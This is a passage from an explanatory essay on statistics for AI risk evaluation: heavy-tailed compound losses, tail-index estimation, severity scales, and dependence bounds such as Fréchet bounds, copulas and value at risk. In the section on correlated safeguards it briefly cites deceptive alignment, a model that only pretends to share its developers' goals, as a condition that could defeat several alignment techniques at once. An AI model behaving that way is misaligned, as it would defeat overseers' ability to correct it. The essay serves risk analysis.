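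*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights of any score that combines them. The weights affect the invented model's composite more than sampling error does. The composite would be 0.77 with 60% of the weight on truthfulness and 10% on each of the other tests, and 0.87 with 60% on agent tasks instead. The same five scores could therefore put the model well below or well above the developer's threshold of 0.82.

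## Adding up harms whose sizes are heavy-tailed

To weight tests by the damage a failure does, an evaluator must know how large that damage can be. Losses have no set upper limit, unlike test scores, which stay between 0 and 1. When losses differ greatly in size, a normal curve can badly understate the chance of a very large total, even if the evaluator knows exactly how often failures occur.

### A random number of losses of random size

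Insurers often model the total loss in a period as a *compound loss*:

S = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The number of incidents, N, is random, and so is the size Z of each one. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply this model to catastrophic risks from AI. In its simplest form, incidents happen independently at a constant rate, which gives N a Poisson distribution, and the sizes are independent draws from one distribution. If λ is the expected number of incidents and a single loss has mean μ and variance σ², then

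mean of S = λμ

variance of S = λ(σ² + μ²)

The μ² term is there because the number of incidents varies. If every loss were exactly $1 million, σ² would be zero but the total would still be uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues mistakenly write the mean instead of its square in one equation, but a later equation has the square.

A safety test helps to estimate only λ, the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. Yu and colleagues added severity data to this kind of calculation. Under typical severity assumptions, they estimated a medium-sized platform's expected liability at around $10,000 a year. An estimate based on typical severities can be much too low if a few losses are enormous.

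### The tail index

The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the probability that a loss exceeds a large value x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The simplest example is the *Pareto distribution*. With a minimum loss of 1, it has

P(Z > x) = x⁻ᵃ for x ≥ 1

If the index is 3, a loss above 20 is 8 times rarer than a loss above 10, and a loss above 2,000 is 8 times rarer than a loss above 1,000. With an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a thin tail, a loss above 20 is about 22,000 times rarer than a loss above 10.

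The index determines whether the mean and variance are finite. If we divide the possible losses into ranges that each end at twice their starting point (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on), each range contributes 2^(1−a) times as much to the mean as the one before, where a is the index. With an index of 3, each contribution is a quarter of the previous one, so their sum is finite. With an index of 1, every range contributes the same amount, so the mean is infinite. For the average squared loss, the factor is 2^(2−a), so the variance is finite only if the index is above 2.

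If losses have an infinite mean, each loss can still be finite, but the average of the recorded losses never converges to a fixed value because losses large enough to change it keep occurring.

Some heavy-tailed distributions have no tail index. The lognormal's tail, for example, eventually falls faster than any power of x, and its mean and variance are always finite. It can still produce losses thousands of times larger than the typical loss.

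### Averages that improve slowly

If the tail index is below 2, the variance is infinite, so neither the classical central limit theorem nor Lindeberg's condition applies. Sums of such losses still approach a limiting shape, but it is a *stable law* other than the normal distribution. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies of it gives the same shape, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal distribution is the only stable law with a finite variance. The others have power-law tails, and the limit has the same tail index as the losses.

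For independent losses with an index between 1 and 2, the typical distance between the total and its mean grows like n^(1/a) instead of √n. Dividing by n shows that the error of the average shrinks only by a factor of n^(1−1/a). The table gives the result for Pareto losses with a minimum of 1:

| Tail index | Mean loss | Variance | Error of the average of 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 10 times smaller than for one loss |
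| 1.5 | 3 | Infinite | About 4.6 times smaller |
| 1.2 | 6 | Infinite | About 2.2 times smaller |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite | The average does not settle |

With an index of 1.5, it would take about 1,000 losses to make the error ten times smaller. The limiting distribution is skewed because harms can be far above the average but not far below it. The sum of a large number of losses with this index is below its mean about two thirds of the time. Total harm would therefore be below the long-run average in most years and far above it in a few.

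Insurers depend on averaging to make their business predictable. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that diversification "breaks down entirely" if tails are heavy enough, because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. This happens for independent losses when the tail index is below 1. An insurer with 100 identical policies collects 100 times the premium of one. Its typical deviation from the expected loss is 10 times as large if the variance is finite and about 22 times as large if the index is 1.5, so pooling still helps. With an index of 0.8, the typical total loss is about 316 times the typical loss on one policy, so the insurer would be safer with fewer customers.

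### One large loss in a large total

Suppose two independent Pareto losses with an index of 3 add up to more than 100. The probability that one of them exceeds 100 by itself is about 2 in a million, while the probability that both exceed 50 is about 6 in 100 billion. The total is therefore almost certainly due to one very large loss and one ordinary loss. This is the *single-big-jump principle*. With exponential losses, one loss above 100 and two losses above 50 are about equally improbable.

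The principle gives a simple approximation for n independent losses with a power-law tail. For a large enough x,

P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ > x) ≈ n × P(Z > x)

If the number of losses is random, as in the compound model, the expected number λ takes the place of n.

Ten losses are enough to show how far this can be from the normal approximation. Let each be a Pareto loss with an index of 3 and a minimum of 1. Their total has a mean of 10 × 1.5 = 15 and a variance of 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, so its standard deviation is about 2.7. A total six standard deviations above the mean is about 31.4. The methods give the following chances of exceeding it:

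| Method | Probability of a total above 31.4 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 in a billion |
| One loss above 31.4 | 1 in 3,100 |
| One loss above 17.9, with the other nine at their mean of 13.5 | 1 in 580 |
| The same, averaged over the likely values of the other nine | About 1 in 500 |

The last row is close to the exact answer, so the normal approximation is too low by a factor of about two million. The variance is finite here, so someone who checked only that condition might have trusted the approximation. The largest loss usually makes up more than half of a total this large. If the ten losses were normal with the same mean and variance, a total of 31.4 would most likely come from each loss being about 3.1, roughly twice its usual size.

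As more losses are added, the middle of the total's distribution becomes close to normal much sooner than the tail does. With a million of these losses, the chance of a total six standard deviations above the mean is about 7 in a million, or about 7,000 times the normal value. The chance that a single loss pushes the total that far shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of losses, so it would take about 50 trillion losses to bring it down to the normal value of one in a billion. The Berry–Esseen bound doesn't apply here because it requires a finite third moment, and the third moment is infinite when the tail index is 3.

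### Estimating the index from a short record

The most common estimator of the tail index, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, uses only the largest losses. Let u be the (k + 1)-th largest loss. Dividing each of the k larger losses by u, taking natural logarithms and averaging them gives an estimate of 1/a:

1/a ≈ [ln(Z₁/u) + ln(Z₂/u) + … + ln(Zₖ/u)] / k

This works because the logarithm of a Pareto loss with minimum 1 has an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/a.

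Suppose the six largest recorded losses, in millions of dollars, are 100, 40, 20, 15, 12 and 10. With u = 10, the five logarithms average 0.99, so the estimated index is about 1.0, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. Without the $100 million loss, the other four would give an index of 1.5 and a finite mean. The 95% interval based on all five losses is 0.33 to 2.06, so the data are consistent with anything from an infinite mean to a finite variance.

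The standard error of the estimate is roughly a/√k, where k is the number of large losses used. Even with 100 large losses, an estimate of 1.5 would have an interval of about 1.2 to 1.8. For Pareto losses with a minimum of 1, the ends of that interval imply means of 6 and 2.25.

Analysts can also fit a curve to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold u, a method known as *peaks over threshold*. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives the usual curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. For losses that exceed u,

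P(Z > y) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential, and if ξ is negative, the losses have an upper limit. Because it covers all three cases, the method is more flexible than Hill's, which assumes a power law.

Both methods depend on the choice of threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, and a high one leaves very few losses to fit. A lognormal distribution can also look like a power law over the range of sizes in a short record, although the two give very different probabilities for a loss a thousand times larger than any in the record.

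Short records also usually make the average loss look too small. Among 100 Pareto losses with an index of 1.5, the largest has a median of about 28, but losses above 28 account for 19% of the true mean. With an index of 1.2, the median of the largest is about 63, and losses above it account for 44%. A typical record of 100 losses therefore contains none of the large losses that make up much of the expected harm. A bootstrap can't correct this, because it resamples only the losses in the record.

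Carpenter and colleagues discuss the related mistake of assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. To avoid it, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that haven't happened and that insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would occur and what it would cost. They modelled this on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

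They also calculate that an analyst who skips this exercise and notices only a share π of an imagined risk will underestimate the expected loss by (1 − π)λμ. For a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $10 billion, noticing only 20% of the risk would make the estimate $40 million a year too low.

This comparison assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which add to the variance, but they acknowledge that no one can check an estimate for an event that hasn't occurred. Scenarios can show that a record is incomplete, but they can't supply a tail index because their frequencies and costs are judgements.

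### The evidence on losses from AI

Perrier offers a mechanism that could produce heavy tails. He imagines a system controlled by a parameter α, such as the amount of computing power or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system moves to a different state and the loss is proportional to (α − α_c)ᵏ, where α_c is the critical value and k depends on the system. A loss above y then requires α to exceed the critical value by an amount proportional to y^(1/k):

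P(loss > y) ≈ P(α > α_c + C × y^(1/k))

How heavy the losses' tail is depends on how α varies. If α has a tail index of 3 and k is 2, the losses have a tail index of 1.5. If α follows a normal curve and k is 1, the losses have a thin tail, even though the system still crosses a threshold. Perrier acknowledges that the tail could be exponential or polynomial. He has no data on α, so the heavy tail in his model comes from an assumption about α.

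His main theorem also conflicts with this example. Under the theorem, the chance of a loss above y equals the chance that α exceeds α_c + η(y), where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Taken literally, this means that every crossing of the threshold would cause a loss larger than any finite amount. In the example, α must exceed the threshold by C × y^(1/k) to cause a loss above y, and that distance grows with y.

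A threshold can also create a power law if the new state is most extreme just past the critical value α_c, a case Perrier mentions. If the loss is proportional to (α − α_c)⁻ᵏ, it exceeds y only when α is within a distance proportional to y^(−1/k) above α_c. If α has a smooth distribution with positive density at the threshold, the losses have a tail index of 1/k. But this requires losses to grow without limit near the threshold, and Perrier doesn't identify an AI system that behaves this way.

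Carpenter and colleagues explain how catastrophic losses add up, but not how large they are. Their simplest example uses exponential losses, which have a thin tail. They say their framework can handle extreme losses, and they cite earlier work that does so. But they also assume that the moments of the loss distribution can be derived from a moment-generating function, which exists only when all the moments are finite. Every power law violates that assumption because its higher moments are infinite. An analyst could still use their compound model with power-law losses, but not every result that relies on their assumptions would carry over.

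Trout and colleagues base their argument on real incidents. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions. The researchers conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control extreme risks. Their conclusion is cautious, but the lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and therefore has an interest in the subject.

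These cases make large losses plausible, but they are little help in estimating the tail index. The amounts in a pending lawsuit are only claims, and cases that reach the news are not a random sample. The largest loss on record also tends to rise as incidents accumulate, whatever the shape of the tail. If the number of incidents quadruples, the largest loss from an exponential distribution rises on average by only 1.4 times the mean loss, while the largest loss from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 becomes about 2.5 times as large. To distinguish between these tails, an analyst would need the sizes of many incidents, recorded consistently.

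Trout and colleagues also note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once. For an insurer, this could act like one very large loss. But the number of customers limits the size of that loss, so concentration alone doesn't produce a power law.

The trend in frequency is more encouraging, at least per use. According to the same researchers, an index of incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But λ in a compound loss is the total number of incidents, which roughly quadrupled over the same period.

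### Caps and thinner tails

Many harms from AI have an upper limit. A shopping agent with a spending limit of $500 can't lose more than $500 in direct payments, and an insurer can cap the payout on every policy. A catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive. Capped losses have finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies to them if they are independent.

A very high cap on losses may make little practical difference. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and any loss above 10,000 is reduced to that amount. The mean is 2.98 and the standard deviation is 19.7. An average would need about 4,400 losses to have a standard error of 10% of the mean, compared with 33 for uncapped losses with an index of 3. Even in a total of 260,000 capped losses, a single loss at the cap would be about as large as the total's standard deviation. Lowering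 the cap to 100 reduces the number of losses needed from 4,400 to about 370, so limits on what a system can do make its harm more predictable as well as smaller.

A cap on an insurer's payments doesn't limit the total harm. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for catastrophes above about $50 billion, which would leave governments and victims to bear the rest of the losses. An insurer's recorded payments could therefore be thin-tailed even if society's losses are heavy-tailed.

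Safety measures can also make severe losses less common. Trout and colleagues describe a programme in which American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled data on malpractice claims and used it to improve practice. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. However, the mean payment per paid claim rose.

Neither side of this argument has established a tail index for AI harms. The sizes of harms could follow a power law with an infinite mean, a lognormal distribution, or a mixture of many small, capped losses with a few very large ones. An analyst who needs a total should calculate it under several of these and check how much the result changes.

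### What an average severity rating hides

When monetary losses aren't available, researchers often ask experts to rate severity from 1 to 5. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over the next five years. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including these two:

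| Rating | Financial loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Under $10,000 | None |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | None |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | More than 1 million |

Most steps on the financial scale multiply the loss by about 100, so averaging the ratings is similar to taking the geometric mean of the losses. The geometric mean can reasonably summarize a typical outcome, but the total harm from many incidents depends on the arithmetic mean.

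Suppose one risk is certain to cause a loss of $10 million, which is rated 3. Another has a 50% chance of a negligible loss, rated 1, and a 50% chance of a loss of $100 billion, the smallest loss rated 5. Its average rating is also 3, but its expected loss is $50 billion, 5,000 times that of the first risk.

The survey has less extreme examples. Three risks had the same mean rating of 3.49, but the experts gave them different chances of a catastrophe: 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition between developers. With a minimum loss of $100 billion per catastrophe, the difference between 21.5% and 16.6% adds at least $4.9 billion to the expected loss. The confidence intervals for these percentages overlap, so the order of the three risks is uncertain. False information had a mean rating only 0.05 lower, at 3.44, but its chance of a catastrophe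 was 12.8%.

A change in the mean rating can be misleading too. Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The mean ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. If each point multiplies the loss by 100, the geometric mean loss becomes 5 to 11 times smaller. Yet for dangerous capabilities, the chance of a catastrophe fell only from 21.5% to about 12%. Catastrophes account for nearly all the expected financial loss on this scale, so if their average size stayed the same, the expected loss would fall by less than half.

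The scale's top level also groups a loss of $100 billion with one of $10 trillion, and a million deaths with human extinction, so readers can't tell from the ratings how heavy the tail is beyond that point. For deaths, the largest toll in level 4 is about 10,000 times the smallest, so the steps don't match those for money. A loss of $50 billion has no level. This gap appeared when the researchers raised the lower limit of the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

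The percentages are also experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the part of the distribution that most affects the expected loss.

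Safety benchmarks have the same problem with scales. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, but only 14 of them give a principled reason for their levels. The reviewers ask benchmark designers to state whether the levels are equal steps, steps in a power law or thresholds for catastrophe. Otherwise, no one can tell whether two failures rated 2 are together as bad as one rated 4. If each step multiplies the harm by 100, the failure rated 4 is 5,000 times worse than the other two together.

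In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) avoid the question by using only the order of the ratings. They use a variant of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is at particular levels of severity. In their data on AI incidents, political and physical harms were the most concentrated. Using only the order suits noisy ratings, and the researchers cite evidence that curators of an incident database often rate the same incident differently. This approach can help people decide which harms to address first, but ranks can't be added up to give a total loss.

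For heavy-tailed harms, the chance that a loss exceeds a given amount is more informative than a mean rating. Saeri and colleagues' data already include such probabilities, because each expert gave one for every level. An evaluator could separately report the chances of a loss above $1 million, $100 million and $100 billion, so readers wouldn't have to agree on how many small harms equal one catastrophe.

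## Combining risks when their dependence is unknown

Most of the totals in the last section depend on the assumption that losses occur independently. Analysts usually know more about each risk on its own than about how often the risks occur together, because a joint failure may never have happened. They can still calculate the lowest and highest combined risk that the separate estimates allow.

### At least one incident, or all of them

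Suppose a company estimates that three kinds of AI incident have yearly chances of 1%, 2% and 3%. The chance of at least one incident in a year is at least 3%, because the most likely kind alone has that chance, and at most 1% + 2% + 3% = 6%, because adding the chances counts a year with several kinds of incident more than once. The chance that all three occur in the same year is at most 1%, the chance of the rarest kind.

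For k risks with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the same reasoning gives the *Fréchet bounds*:

max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₖ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

The chance that all the events happen is 100% minus the chance that at least one doesn't, so an upper bound on the second chance gives a lower bound on the first. Here the events have 99%, 98% and 97% chances of not happening. These add up to more than 100%, so the upper bound is 100% and the lower bound is zero.

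| | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | 3% | 5.9% | 6% |
| All three incidents | 0 | 0.0006% | 1% |

Assuming independence causes little error in the estimated probability of at least one incident. When risks are small, independent incidents rarely coincide, so this estimate is close to the upper bound. It can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points or too high by a factor of about two. But the estimated probability of all three incidents is the product of their individual probabilities, and it can be too low by a factor of about 1,700.

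Layered safeguards allow harm only when every layer misses the same dangerous request. For example, a model's refusal training might miss 1% of these requests, an output filter 2% and a human reviewer 3%. All three could miss one in 167,000 dangerous requests, if their misses are independent, or one in 100, if the filter and the reviewer miss everything the refusal training misses. The separate miss rates aren't enough to determine how often all three fail together.

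### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

A moderate shared weakness can make it far more likely that all ten safeguards fail together. Suppose some condition raises every safeguard's failure rate to 80% in 5% of cases, and the rate is 6.3% in the other 95%, which keeps each safeguard's overall rate at 10%. Even if the safeguards fail independently once we know whether the condition is present, all ten fail in 0.05 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5%, of cases. This is more than 50 million times the rate under full independence.

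Dung and Mai looked for conditions that could make seven techniques for aligning AI systems with human intentions fail. One was *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. They found that three techniques that need few extra resources to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

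They call the analysis exploratory. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail, so it doesn't provide a joint failure probability. It does support their advice that developers should often prefer a safeguard with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the same weaknesses. For example, if an existing safeguard fails 1% of the time, adding another that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 1%. Adding one that fails independently 10% of the time reduces the risk to 0.1%.

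### What a correlation leaves open

Analysts often describe dependence with a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between each pair of risks. In the example of the ten safeguards and the shared condition, the correlation between any two failures is 0.29. Suppose instead that in 29% of cases all ten safeguards rely on one component and succeed or fail together, and otherwise they fail independently. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time and every correlation is still 0.29, but the chance that all ten fail is 2.9% instead of 0.5%.

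A *copula* describes the dependence completely. To construct one, we replace each loss with its percentile, so that a loss larger than 99% of possible losses of its kind becomes 0.99. The copula C is the joint distribution of these percentiles. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that loss i is at most x, then

P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₖ ≤ xₖ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₖ(xₖ))

Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution has this form. An analyst can therefore estimate the size of each loss separately and then try several copulas without changing those estimates. C is the product of the percentiles if the losses are independent, and the smallest percentile if they always rise and fall together.

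Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), explain why correlation is a poor substitute for a copula. Correlation is a natural measure for losses that are jointly normal, or that belong to the wider elliptical family, but it can mislead for others. For some pairs of losses, not every correlation between −1 and 1 is possible. If the logarithms of two losses are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the correlation between the losses themselves must lie between −0.09 and 0.67. At a correlation of 0.67, each loss determines the other exactly, but an analyst might call the dependence moderate. Some heavy-tailed losses have infinite variance, so their correlation doesn't exist.

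The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. The *Gaussian copula* has the dependence of jointly normal quantities. The *t copula* takes its dependence from Student's t distribution, in which a shared random factor occasionally makes all the quantities larger at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how strong this effect is, and lower values make joint extremes more common. The table gives the chance that one loss is extreme when another is, for a correlation of 0.5 in both copulas and four degrees of freedom in the t copula:

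| Both losses are among their worst | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 25% |

As the losses become more extreme, this chance approaches a limit called the *tail dependence*. The limit is zero for a Gaussian copula unless the correlation is 1, so the losses become independent in the extreme tail. It is about 0.25 for this t copula. Even with a correlation of zero, a t copula with four degrees of freedom has a tail dependence of about 0.08.

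At any finite level, the Gaussian copula still gives far more joint extremes than independence does. But an analyst who chose it because it fitted ordinary incidents could greatly underestimate the chance of two catastrophes in the same year. Ordinary incidents give little evidence about which copula is right, because the two differ most in the extremes, where there are hardly any data.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

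Insurers and banks often summarise a distribution of losses with one of two numbers. The 95% *value at risk* is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. The 95% *expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Only expected shortfall reflects how large the losses beyond the value at risk are.

Value at risk can also rise when risks are pooled. Suppose each of two AI agents has a 4% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss and otherwise causes none. Each agent's 95% value at risk is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. Its expected shortfall is $8 million, because four-fifths of the worst 5% of cases have a $10 million loss and the rest have none.

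An insurer that covers both agents has these totals:

| How the losses are related | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Independent | $10 million | $10.3 million |
| Always in the same year | $0 | $16 million |

If the agents' losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so the pair's value at risk is $10 million, even though each agent's is zero. A company could therefore appear to remove its risk by splitting the agents between two subsidiaries. Expected shortfall doesn't have this flaw, because the shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the separate shortfalls, which is $16 million here.

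In the table, perfect correlation produces the lowest value at risk, because both losses then fall in the same 4% of years, too few to affect the 95% value at risk. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann describe the belief that the highest correlation produces the highest value at risk as another pitfall.

### The range of possible values at risk

For a total of two losses, we can derive the bounds on value at risk directly. Suppose each loss is at least $1 million and exceeds x million with probability 1/x², a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. The 99% value at risk of each loss is $10 million, because 1/10² is 1%. The value at risk of their total depends on the dependence:

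| Dependence | 99% value at risk of the total |
|---|---|
| Best case | $11 million |
| Independent | About $16 million |
| Always at the same percentile | $20 million |
| Worst case | About $28 million |

The total's value at risk is at least $11 million, because one loss exceeds $10 million in 1% of cases and the other is at least $1 million.

In the worst case, both losses have their worst 1% in the same years, but within those years the largest values of one occur with the smallest values of the other. For example, a loss at the 99.9th percentile occurs with one at the 99.1st. The total is smallest when both losses are at the 99.5th percentile, or $14.1 million each, so it is at least $28.3 million in 1% of years. If both losses were always at the same percentile, the total in some of these years would be only slightly above $20 million. The worst case has a higher minimum total because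 it spreads the losses more evenly across these years.

With more than two losses, exact formulas exist only in special cases. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020) gives bounds that are exact when larger losses are always less likely than smaller ones, as they are here. In other cases, analysts can use the rearrangement algorithm, which *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) credits to Puccetti and Rüschendorf and to Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf.

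To find the worst case, the program makes a table with one column for each loss, filled with values from the worst 1% of that loss. Each row is one possible joint outcome. The program then reorders each column in turn, putting its largest values in the rows where the other columns have the smallest sums, until the row totals stop changing. The smallest row total approximates the worst-case value at risk. *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) addresses this method's numerical difficulties and proposes an adaptive version.

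### When the bounds are too wide

Bounds that assume nothing about dependence may be too wide to guide a decision. According to *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018), the lower and upper bounds are "impractically far apart" in real applications. For example, the probability that three safeguards all fail might be known only to lie between zero and 1%. A regulator who always planned for the upper bound would give a developer no credit for adding safeguards that are no more reliable than the existing ones.

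The width of the range doesn't matter if every value in it leads to the same decision. A company that accepts a yearly risk of up to 8% doesn't need to know how the three incidents are related, because the chance of at least one can't exceed 6%. If its limit is 4%, it does need to know, because the chance could be above or below that limit.

Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose the company has established that any two of the three incidents are independent. The two rarest then occur together with probability 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, so the chance of all three is at most that. This upper bound is 50 times lower than the one without that knowledge, but still 33 times the probability under full independence.

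Identifying a common cause can help even more. Suppose a defect in the underlying model occurs in 0.2% of years and always causes all three incidents. The chance of all three is then at least 0.2% instead of zero. If the incidents are otherwise independent, the chance is 0.2004%, almost entirely because of the defect. If the company knows only that the defect occurs in 0.1% to 0.3% of years, the chance of all three is also about 0.1% to 0.3%.

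The lower bound in this example depends only on the defect, but the narrow range also depends on the assumption that nothing else links the incidents. A second common cause could raise the chance of all three incidents to as much as 1%. The company therefore has to look for other common causes as well as estimate the one it has found.

Other information can narrow the bounds on totals. *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* lists evidence that risks are positively or negatively dependent, limits on the variance of the total, and models in which shared factors explain part of the dependence. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (2021) studies cases in which one loss can never exceed another. The two Pareto losses above have the same distribution, so if one never exceeded the other, they would always be equal, and the value at risk of their total would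 be exactly $20 million.

### Dependence in quantitative AI risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has published one of the most detailed methods for estimating harm from AI in money or lives. The method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), divides an attack into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

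If an attack needs every step to succeed, the method multiplies the steps' probabilities without assuming that the steps are independent. Experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker has an AI model with a particular benchmark score. The product is correct if attackers can reach a step only after completing all the earlier ones. Conditioning on the benchmark score also accounts for some of the dependence that comes from using the same AI model at every step.

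Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence remains, because the models record only whether a step succeeded. An attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts as fully successful, even if those traces make later steps harder.

When an attacker has alternative ways to complete a step, the models do assume that the alternatives succeed or fail independently. This assumption matters more here than it did for the rare incidents because the probabilities are larger. If two alternatives each succeed half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 50% to 100% depending on how they are related. If both rely on the same AI-written malware, the chance is probably nearer 50%, so assuming independence would overestimate the risk.

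In other parts of the model, ignoring dependence can lead to underestimating the risk. Murray and colleagues note that they don't model the relationship between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although a higher chance might attract more attackers. Suppose each of these two factors is equally likely to be 50% below or 50% above its average. If they always rise and fall together, expected damage is 25% higher than the product of the averages. If all four factors in the damage formula move together in this way, expected damage is about 2.6 times that product.

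The method captures part of this effect in its simulations. Each simulated outcome uses a single expert's estimates for every factor, so an expert who is pessimistic about all four contributes high totals. A simulation that chose a different expert for each factor would lose that pattern. The analyst can also add a shared variable for a cause that affects several steps, such as an attacker's skill. Murray and colleagues mention copulas as a way to model dependence without an identified cause, but left them out of the cyber models for simplicity. They advise against using the exact numbers from those models for decisions.

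*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. It calls this assumption "rarely justified" because AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

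They also warn that the uncertainty in the correlations between parameters may outweigh the benefit of including them. Ten parameters, for example, have 45 pairwise correlations. This is a serious objection to estimating a full correlation matrix from expert opinion. It applies less to modelling a shared cause, because linking ten parameters to one common capability takes about ten numbers instead of 45.

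*Bayesian networks* can represent such causes. They are diagrams in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to decide when an AI-enabled threat has reached an unacceptable level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists Bayesian networks and copulas among the available tools.

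A Bayesian network needs many estimates if its variables have many direct causes. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless the analyst adds simplifying assumptions. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard networks can't contain loops, so they don't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

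Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and comparing their results. Agreement should increase confidence only if the models differ in how they treat dependence. Five models that all multiply the failure rates of the same safeguards could agree closely and all be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

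## Intervals and comparisons that do not assume normality

An evaluator who doubts that the composite's error is normal can still calculate an interval for the composite. The methods below replace the normality assumption with weaker ones, such as known limits on each item's score. Most still require independent items, or at least independent groups of items, and methods with stronger guarantees usually give wider intervals.

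### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the terms of a sum are independent and lie between known limits. A composite needs the version for terms with different ranges, because one agent task counts for more than one truthfulness question. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it. If S is the sum and term i lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, then

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/R), where R = Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²

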